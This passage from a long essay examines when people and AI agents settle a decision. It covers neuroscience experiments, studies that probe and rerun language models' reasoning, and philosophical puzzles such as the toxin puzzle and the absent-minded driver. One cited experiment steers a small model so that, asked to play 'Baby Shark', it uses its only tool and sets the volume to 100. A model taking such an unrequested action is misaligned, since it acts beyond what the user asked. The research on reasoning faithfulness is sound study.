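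Neither figure shows when a person settled on a choice. A player may have settled on pressing the button a second earlier, so that no further thought about the game would have changed her mind, and still have been able to stop when the light turned red. Libet's clock dates the moment of awareness and can't show when stopping became impossible. Only the rat experiment directly tested when evidence about the options stopped affecting the choice, but rats can't report when they became aware of their choice.

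An experiment on people comes closer to connecting awareness with settling. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, five participants watched moving dots for a time that the experimenter set, answered after a delay, and then moved a clock hand back to where it had been when they felt they had decided. The study explains that feeling as the crossing of a threshold, like the one in the drift-diffusion model. If this is right, people may often become aware of a decision at about the time they settle, at least in simple tasks like this one.

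### From two targets to a career

All these tasks are short, and most are highly practised. A monkey in the dots task has two possible answers, each with its own eye movement. Stine and colleagues doubt that the colliculus ends every kind of decision, and think it more plausible that each decision ends in the circuits that will carry it out. For a reach, those might be the circuits that control the arm. It is much less clear which circuits would end a decision to study law, since no particular movement carries it out.

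Luo and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to decisions that take between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds. The number of options matters even for simple movements. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people found it easier to stop a reach when they had been choosing between two targets than when they had only one, perhaps because competition between the two plans had weakened both. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones, so it may not precede important choices.

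A longer decision also gives the agent more chances to reopen it. The rat's clicks stop after a second, and it gets its water soon afterwards. Someone who chooses a career on Monday may change her mind when she remembers an objection on Tuesday or hears of a better offer on Friday. Her brain may have crossed a threshold on Monday, much as the rat's did, but she had settled on the career only if Friday's offer could no longer change her mind.

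## When language models fix an answer

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. They can stop the model after any word, copy its exact state and run it from there many times to see whether it gives the same answer. They can also make it answer early, or change what it has written and see whether its answer changes.

### A draw between two words

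A language model produces text one token at a time. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the network's next input.

Suppose the depot asks a language model what to do with a damaged parcel, and the model has so far written "This parcel should go to the". The network gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, and the sampler draws "left". The model then writes reasons for using the left bin and orders the arm to move. The decision could be the pair of probabilities, the draw, or something in the text that follows.

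Whether the decision point is the output of the probabilities or the draw depends on where one sets the boundary between agent and environment. If the sampler is part of the environment, the agent's action is to output the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. That action is the same whichever word the sampler draws, and the agent observes the word as it would the result of someone else's die roll. If the sampler is part of the agent, the action is the word "left", and both words were possible until the draw.

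The difference matters when an engineer changes the sampler's temperature, a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the chance of "left" is 0.6. At T = 0.5, it is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69,

and as T approaches 0, it approaches 1. The network outputs the same probabilities each time, so an agent without the sampler has done nothing different. An agent with the sampler has gone from leaning towards the left bin to always choosing it. The network alone never picks a bin, which is a reason to include the sampler when asking what the depot's system decided.

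Even then, the draw may not settle where the parcel goes. Suppose that 95% of runs that continue from "left" end with the parcel in the left bin, but only 10% of those that continue from "right" do. Before the draw, the chance of the left bin is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

Drawing the first word moves the probability of choosing the left bin to 0.95 or 0.10, so the draw largely settles the choice. But a model that often corrects itself might choose the left bin in 61% of runs whichever word came first. The draw would then settle nothing, and we would have to look for the decision later in the text. We can find out which kind of model the depot has by rerunning it, but not by moving the boundary.

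### Rerunning from every point

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of an answer, they ran the model 30 times from each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%. They then looked for points where the mix of final answers changed abruptly, and found at least one in 63% of answers when the task was to join the last letters of four names, in 43% for exam questions from many subjects, and in none when the task was to keep track of a coin.

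In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens or so, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote the name Mia Sara, and from that point nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara. In a physics question, the answer depended on a draw much like the one in the depot. The model had just written an equation that gave 8.9, but the next token had a 54% probability of being "9", which led to the wrong answer, and a 29% probability of being "8".

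Bigelow and colleagues note that a person who says "hole" when she means "hotel" is unlikely to change her story to fit, whereas a language model might. They suggest this may be because people usually have some plan before they speak, while these models decide what to say as they go. On the event view, the physics draw has the timing of a decision, since several answers were open before it and one was strongly favoured after it. But nothing favoured "9" except the probabilities the sampler received.

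Newer "reasoning" models write much longer explanations before they answer than GPT-3.5 did, and can correct an early mistake. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. They treated the answer as fixed once more than 98% of the reruns agreed. Before that point, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

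In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. In its 13th sentence, it began to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of reruns that ended in the correct answer rose sharply. It didn't calculate 19 until more than 20 sentences later. The plan to convert the number had made the correct answer likely before the model calculated it, much as the sorting robot's program and a motionless parcel fix the result before the robot starts comparing.

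### Making the model answer early

A method that takes less computation is to cut the reasoning off after some sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that this forced answering did not reveal the importance of the 13th sentence. Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it stopped at the cut, whereas rerunning measures what it would answer after it finished reasoning. In this respect a forced answer resembles the default act of Skyrms's deliberators.

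Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to select a tool, such as a search function, the answer hardly ever changed. In multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer also changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per question.

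The title's claim that models decide early goes further than these results do. One can identify the last change only in hindsight, and there would be a long stretch after it even if the answer never settled. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences and its forced answer has a 2% chance of changing at each one, right up to the end. The average number of sentences after the last change would be

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42,

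if one counts all 100 when there is no change. So the 760 tokens don't show that the model had settled. The questions on which the answer never changed are better evidence, but they too show only that the reasoning the model happened to write made no difference. Settling requires that other considerations would have made no difference either.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also tracked confidence in forced answers, using three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They defined the "commitment boundary" as the sentence that raised confidence most. Some sentence must always do so, so the size of the rise matters more than the fact that there is one. For the model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close to either its starting level or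 its final level, so it seems to have jumped, as the state of the rats' brains did, rather than climbed in small steps.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Google's gemma-4 and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Before that point, the models sometimes confidently gave other answers and later dropped them. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added words push a model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. They also point out that a long task with tools may have no single final answer, and so perhaps no such boundary.

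The timing differs in other tasks. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models doing arithmetic could often give the correct answer before any reasoning, then lost it partway through and recovered it. Commitment, defined as giving the correct answer and never a wrong one afterwards, came mostly near the end. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option already ranked first by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed first at every later check.

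### Reading the answer from the network

Researchers can also look for the answer in the network's internal activity, without interrupting the text. They usually train a probe, a small program that learns to predict the final answer from that activity. A probe can do this before the model has written anything. *MicroLens* (2026) reads words from the network's layers. In one of its examples, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word at the question mark, long before the model, Gemma-3-4B-it, wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

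In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five small models' answers to yes-or-no questions just before the models began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 on whether a sentence contained an anachronism and on whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models were probably still working out many of those answers as they wrote.

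Difficulty had a similar effect in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted well from the start. For 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. For a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance even on the recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. An answer therefore seems to be readable early when the question is easy for that particular model.

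Scalena and colleagues found instead that model family mattered more than task difficulty. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, and one would expect the earliest answers on those questions.

A probe's confident early reading can also be wrong about the model's final answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first rated the answer that would be right in Python 2 as most likely, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model's text mentioned a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Treating the 90% reading as the moment of decision would have placed the decision too early and misidentified the model's answer.

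A probe that appears to detect a model's choice may also be detecting only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles in which it discussed several named candidates before choosing one. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same internal states to find the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion, probing still identified the answer no better than chance, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

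In the same paper, a different model, Qwen3-8B, gave the opposite result on multiple-choice exam questions. The final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the option the model was about to mention, and it was readable even before any option had appeared in the text. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which of these differences reversed the result.

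### Changing the text or the network

An answer that a probe can read might have no influence on the model's final output. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the model and see whether its output changes.

Cox and colleagues replaced the models' written reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. But when they replaced the reasoning with false reasoning that supported the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. Probes had predicted these answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. The models therefore had an answer before they began to reason, but that answer wasn't yet fixed.

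*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced models' reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the same models had written for other questions. This lowered the average probability of the original answer in every model it tested, which suggests that the reasoning's content mattered, not just the extra computation.

To test their commitment boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems by up to five, then made the model answer.

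| Share of numbers changed | Answer stays the same, changes before the boundary | Answer stays the same, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Earlier numbers clearly mattered more. The comparison isn't quite even, because when the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed all the later text, which might have corrected the errors. Scalena and colleagues conclude that reasoning after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. That describes what happens when the text is unaltered, but when half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the model still responded somewhat to new considerations.

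Researchers can also interfere with the internal signal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small models decide whether to use a tool. Probes could predict the decision very well before the first word of reasoning. They did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered, and the early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added a pattern to the network's activity to push it towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest settings this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push, while a pattern from an unrelated task reversed none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B originally replied that it had no way to play music. With the pattern added, it reasoned that it should use its only tool, and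 set the volume to 100.

These results show that the pattern affects the choice. They are weaker evidence that the model had chosen before it began to reason, because the researchers kept adding the pattern while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues did the same in a similar experiment. Stopping the addition at the first word of reasoning would better test whether the early state fixes the outcome.

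Han and colleagues intervened at a single point. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate, they replaced part of its internal state with the state from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no replacement. The signal that the probe had read accurately therefore controlled the next name but had almost no visible effect on the final answer. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and it doesn't show that such a change can never affect the answer.

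In GPT-3.5's answer about the actress, by contrast, a single name changed nearly everything that followed. The two models differ, but the names also played different roles. GPT-3.5 gave "Mia Sara" as the result of its first step and built the rest of the answer on it, whereas Qwen3.5-4B was only mentioning a candidate that it could still reject. Similarly, drawing "left" in the depot's answer may settle where the parcel goes if the word starts an instruction, but only which bin the model discusses first if it is still listing the bins it might use, even with the same probabilities.

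## What having decided changes

The sorting robot can't change its result once it has stopped reading frames, but people and language models usually can. If an agent can always start deliberating again, it isn't obvious how having decided differs from currently favouring one option.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions have inertia. Someone who intends to do something normally keeps that intention, without rethinking it, until she acts or something makes her reconsider. A person who is still deciding has no such default, and will switch as soon as another option looks better. Agents with limited time need this stability. The woman in Soteriou's example could hardly plan her day around visiting an island if she expected to reconsider the visit every hour.

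An engineer could give the robot something similar. Suppose it keeps reading frames after choosing a bin. With invented numbers, it chooses "left" when the score reaches 10 in favour of left, and then switches only if the score reaches 15 in favour of right. A score of 12 for right would make an undecided robot choose right, but this one stays with left, so its earlier choice has a measurable effect.

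The higher threshold doesn't show that the robot has a reason to keep to its choice. If deciding alone created such a reason, anyone could acquire a reason to do something foolish by deciding to do it. Bratman calls this bootstrapping, and most accounts are designed to avoid it.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a past decision does give what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard other reasons. Suppose the woman studied the tide tables at home and decided to cross to the island at noon. The next day she stands on the quay, cold and without the tables. Her memory of the decision gives her a reason to cross at noon and to ignore everything else that bears on the question. She has shared the work of deliberation with her earlier self and doesn't have to repeat it.

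This reason is valid only if she was thinking properly when she decided, judged by what she still cares about, and is not in a better position to judge now. She must also have grounds to expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she set the decision aside and deliberated today, in conditions as good as yesterday's. If she can see a storm coming that she didn't know about at home, she has to think again.

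On this account, the decision stands in for the reasons behind it and adds nothing to their weight, so there is no bootstrapping. It mostly changes how she comes to cross at noon, though it may also prevent a worse choice if she is too cold to think clearly. Ferrero accepts the surprising consequence that if dividing up deliberation were the only purpose of such decisions, an agent that could always deliberate perfectly would not need them, because it could make long-range plans by predicting what it would choose later.

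John Broome's account, which Ferrero rejects, is less demanding. It requires a person either to carry out her intention or to repudiate it, and repudiating it takes at least a moment's thought. If she doesn't repudiate it, a causal tendency usually leads her to act. Ferrero objects that this makes a decision resemble a lit fuse, which she can control only by putting it out. The modified robot fits Broome's description better than Ferrero's, because the higher threshold keeps it committed to "left" whether or not it has reason to trust its earlier comparison.

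### A million dollars for an intention

The woman decides to visit the island because she wants to go there. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which a person benefits only from the decision itself. A billionaire shows someone a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she would drink it.

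She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by tomorrow afternoon she will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She might plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, but then she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and at most intends to form that intention. The contract rules out outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

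Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want to intend, just as they can't believe whatever they want to believe. Evidence limits what they believe, and reasons for acting limit what they intend. In his toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars just for intending to drink a toxin, so she has a strong reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. This counts against Shepherd's suggestion that people can form intentions at will, at least when they see no point in the intended act.

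Ferrero's conditions give the same result. If she deliberated from scratch tomorrow afternoon, she would conclude that she shouldn't drink, so tonight's decision would give her no valid reason to. If she understands this at midnight, she can't expect to act on the decision. Bratman's inertia seems more promising because it can work without her thinking about reasons. If she somehow formed the intention and never reconsidered it, she would drink. But she would have to get through a whole morning without doing so, with the money already in the bank and an unpleasant afternoon ahead.

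### A lift out of the desert

In a similar case, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man with no money on him is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She is very good at such predictions. Once they are in town, nobody can make him pay, and paying will gain him nothing further.

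Suppose that his life is worth $1 million to him and that 99% of her predictions are right, whichever kind of man she meets. A man who would pay can expect

0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010,

and a man who would keep his money can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000.

In both cases the benefit comes before the act and the downside comes with it, but the benefit depends on slightly different things. The scanner checks for an intention at midnight, so a woman who sincerely intended to drink and later changed her mind would keep her million. The driver predicts whether the man will actually pay. If the man sincerely intends to pay but would change his mind at the cash machine, an accurate driver leaves him in the desert, so he needs to have settled the matter and not merely formed an intention.

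An agent can handle such problems in three well-known ways. A sophisticated agent, like Ulysses in the earlier example, predicts what it will later choose and takes that as given. A resolute agent carries out the plan that was best at the outset, even if the remaining step is no longer worth taking on its own. Edward McClennen defended this approach. The third way, physical commitment, changes the later situation so that the agent can't abandon the plan or no longer wants to.

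| Way of choosing | Toxin puzzle | Desert, if the driver predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, with no way to commit | No money and no illness | Left behind |
| Resolute | $1 million and a day's illness | A lift for $1,000 |
| Physical commitment | Excluded by the contract | A lift for $1,000 and the cost of committing |

A sophisticated agent will use physical commitment when it can, which is why Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. The man in the desert could hand over his passport as security until he has paid.

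Resolute choice doesn't need a commitment device like the rope or the passport, but it is harder to justify. At the cash machine, the resolute man gives up $1,000 for something he already has. He can truthfully say that he is alive only because he is a man who pays, but he would stay alive if he now kept the money. Kavka mentions "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a man would have an ordinary reason to pay, because breaking his word would hurt his pride. But that would make him a sophisticated agent with unusual tastes, whose promise works as a commitment, rather than a resolute one. Ferrero would add that he pays as an indirect *result* of his decision and not directly out of it.

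### Agents that alter themselves

The mast and the passport are outside the agent, but an embedded agent can also change itself. A robot stranded in the desert might add a line to its program that makes it pay on arrival without comparing paying with anything else. In terms of Cartesian frames, it would have deleted a row. The robot couldn't have intended to pay while expecting to reconsider, so it removed the step where it would reconsider. If the driver can read its code, she can also predict payment more reliably than she could by reading a man's face.

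One edit may not be enough, because a robot that can rewrite itself in the desert can do so again at the cash machine, and a sophisticated robot will expect to. The new program must therefore either be unable to remove the line or have goals that give it no reason to.

In the toxin puzzle, editing one's own code to implant an intention looks much like the hypnosis that the contract excludes. But an embedded agent can't neatly separate implanting an intention from forming one, because forming any intention changes it physically in a way that makes a later act more likely. On Ferrero's account, an ordinary decision is different because the agent's own judgement still controls the act when the time comes. One could test this by changing something that the agent had not foreseen. Suppose the driver turns out to have stolen the traveller's watch during the journey. A man who had merely decided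 to pay could refuse because of the theft, whereas the robot with the extra line of code would pay anyway.

Self-alteration therefore has a drawback even when the edit itself uses no resources, and outside commitments can be expensive. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) adds a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign it, and then has to pay a $2,000 penalty if it takes both boxes. Once it has signed, the extra $1,000 in box A is no longer worth taking. A causal agent values signing at $700,000. Without the contract, it would take both boxes, which it values at $501,000 because it gives box B a 50% chance of being full. It therefore signs, paying $300,000 to stop itself from taking an extra $1,000. An evidential agent expects to take only box B anyway, values this at $990,000, and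 refuses the contract.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also have reason to reconsider a plan when nothing tempting or unexpected has happened. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

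He can't plan to continue once and then exit, because he would have to know which junction he was at. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he reaches a junction. He knew that this would happen, and he wants the same things as before, so it seems that he should keep to his plan. But he could also work out what is best given where he might be. On this plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he chooses a new p for this junction and any later one, he can expect

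3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × [p + 4(1 − p)] = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3, while keeping to p = 2/3 gives 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to exit more often. But if he drove home every night with p = 1/3, he would average only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, and not what he does at the other one. He should therefore treat the probability of continuing at the other junction as fixed at 2/3. Continuing here is then worth

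3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5,

and exiting is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

Neither is better, so he has no reason to change his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* restates the conclusion that the best decision in the bar is also the best on the road.

The absent-minded driver will be in the same state of mind at both junctions. *Absent Minded Driver Dilemma* points out that his poor memory is enough to correlate his two choices, without any predictor. It is natural to regard a change of mind at one junction as a single exception, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why he should do so when he will face identical circumstances at the next.

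The reply also depends on his having something like a coin to toss. Without one, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches a junction, he is equally likely to be at either. Even if he treats his behaviour at the other junction as fixed, exiting is worth

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.

So he exits, and if he reasons this way at every junction, he always ends up in the disastrous area. Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is strongest in this version, and see no reason why a theory of rational choice should assume that people can randomise.

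They also describe a driver who uses a computer program to choose. At each junction the program recommends a probability of continuing, and the driver can either accept it or permanently replace the program with one that uses a different probability. Suppose the old program uses 2/3 and its replacement would use 1/3. If he believes he always keeps the old program, replacing it is worth 1.8 and keeping it is worth 1.6, as before. If he believes he always replaces it, he must be at the first junction, because he would never face this choice again after replacing it. Keeping the old program is then worth 2 and replacing it is worth 1. Like the man in Damascus, he has a reason to do the opposite of whatever he expects to do.

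The ability to alter himself therefore makes the absent-minded driver worse off. It gives him control over both junctions from either one, which Aumann and colleagues say he doesn't have. An agent in the desert benefits from such control because it uses it before the driver makes her prediction, but the absent-minded driver gets it on the road, after he has already made the best plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the difficulty to an ambiguity in the standard decision tree, which doesn't specify whether the driver decides at a junction or only carries out a decision he made in the bar. The distinction affects what he should do if his memory is poor, but not if it is perfect. If he decides in the bar and only follows instructions on the road, the plan of 2/3 stands, and he never makes the calculation that gives 1/3.

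### An act or a whole policy

The man's plan in the bar is a policy, because it covers everything he might do on the way home. At a junction, he chooses a single act. Everitt and colleagues draw this distinction for agents inside their environments. Hidden facts about such an agent can influence both what it does and what happens to it, so its acts are evidence about those facts. When the agent evaluates an option, it can count as evidence either its next act alone or its policy for the rest of its life. They describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

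In their example, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Seeing a doctor lowers an agent's payoff by 4 and prevents any illness, while an untreated parasite lowers it by 10. An agent that doesn't see the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy and has a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the payoff. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. An evidential agent that meets a kitten will leave it alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection.

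Before any kitten appears, an agent that evaluates one act at a time learns nothing about its health from not seeing the doctor. It has a 2/5 chance of being infected and meeting no kitten. If it does meet one and leaves it alone, the chance that it is infected is only 1/21. Not seeing the doctor is therefore worth

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3,

so it pays 4 to see the doctor. An agent that evaluates whole policies also counts the fact that it *would* leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy. For this agent, the chance of being infected and meeting no kitten is only 10/31, and the same policy is worth

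10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5.

It doesn't see the doctor. It has taken comfort from its good behaviour towards a kitten it may never meet.

The second figure depends on the probability assigned to an act that has no effect. In the model, an infected agent that meets no kitten still has to take this second act, and the calculation gives the act in its policy a probability of 1/2. If that act were almost certain, the same formula would make the policy worth about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence can therefore be swayed by how it models acts that don't matter. Causal agents don't have this problem. Everitt and colleagues prove that they evaluate acts and policies alike, because they don't treat their own choices as evidence.

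An agent can also rate a policy highly without being committed to it. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into box B before choosing, the policy-based agent values looking and then taking only B at $990,000, the same as taking only B without looking. But after seeing the contents, it would take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still follow at each later step, so it plans around its later choice, as Ulysses did, and doesn't look.

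### Functional decision theory as a theory of commitment

Functional decision theory doesn't impose this restriction. It recommends paying at the cash machine because a man whose decision function returned "keep the money" would probably still be in the desert. There is an argument for reading the theory as one of commitment rather than one of which choices are rational.

Causal decision theorists accept the argument's first premise, that before he meets the driver, the man should bind himself to pay if he can. He can't foresee every such case, so he should resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind himself to do. If he keeps this resolution, he will pay at the cash machine out of loyalty to his earlier self. He doesn't have to believe that paying affects the driver's past prediction, or even that paying is rational at the time.

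The difference is clearest in an extreme case, which I have adapted slightly from William MacAskill. A woman must take one of two boxes. She can see a bomb in the left one, which will kill her if she takes it. If she takes the right one, she will have to spend a few hours cleaning. A predictor put the bomb there only because it expected her to take the right box, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because someone with a policy of taking it almost always finds it empty and has nothing to clean. Many people think it absurd to call this choice rational. On the commitment reading, we can agree with them and still say that her bet was excellent when she made it and that she has been extraordinarily unlucky.

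I find this reading easier to accept, but it doesn't support everything the theory recommends. As in the blackmail case, it gives no reason to act to people who never considered the question beforehand. For people who did consider it, it is unclear which earlier self they should be loyal to, because which commitment would have been good depends on what they knew at the time. Agents in a commitment race face the same difficulty when they choose how early to fix a policy.

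The resolution must also hold, and the toxin puzzle gives a reason to doubt that it would. A woman who resolves to honour every useful commitment knows that she will sometimes have nothing left to gain by honouring one. If she can't intend to drink the toxin, it isn't clear how she can intend to honour all such commitments. People do sometimes get up at six because they resolved to the night before, though staying in a warm bed is a much weaker reason to reconsider than avoiding a bomb. A program that can rewrite itself may not have to rely on resolve, provided that the rewritten version can't undo the change.
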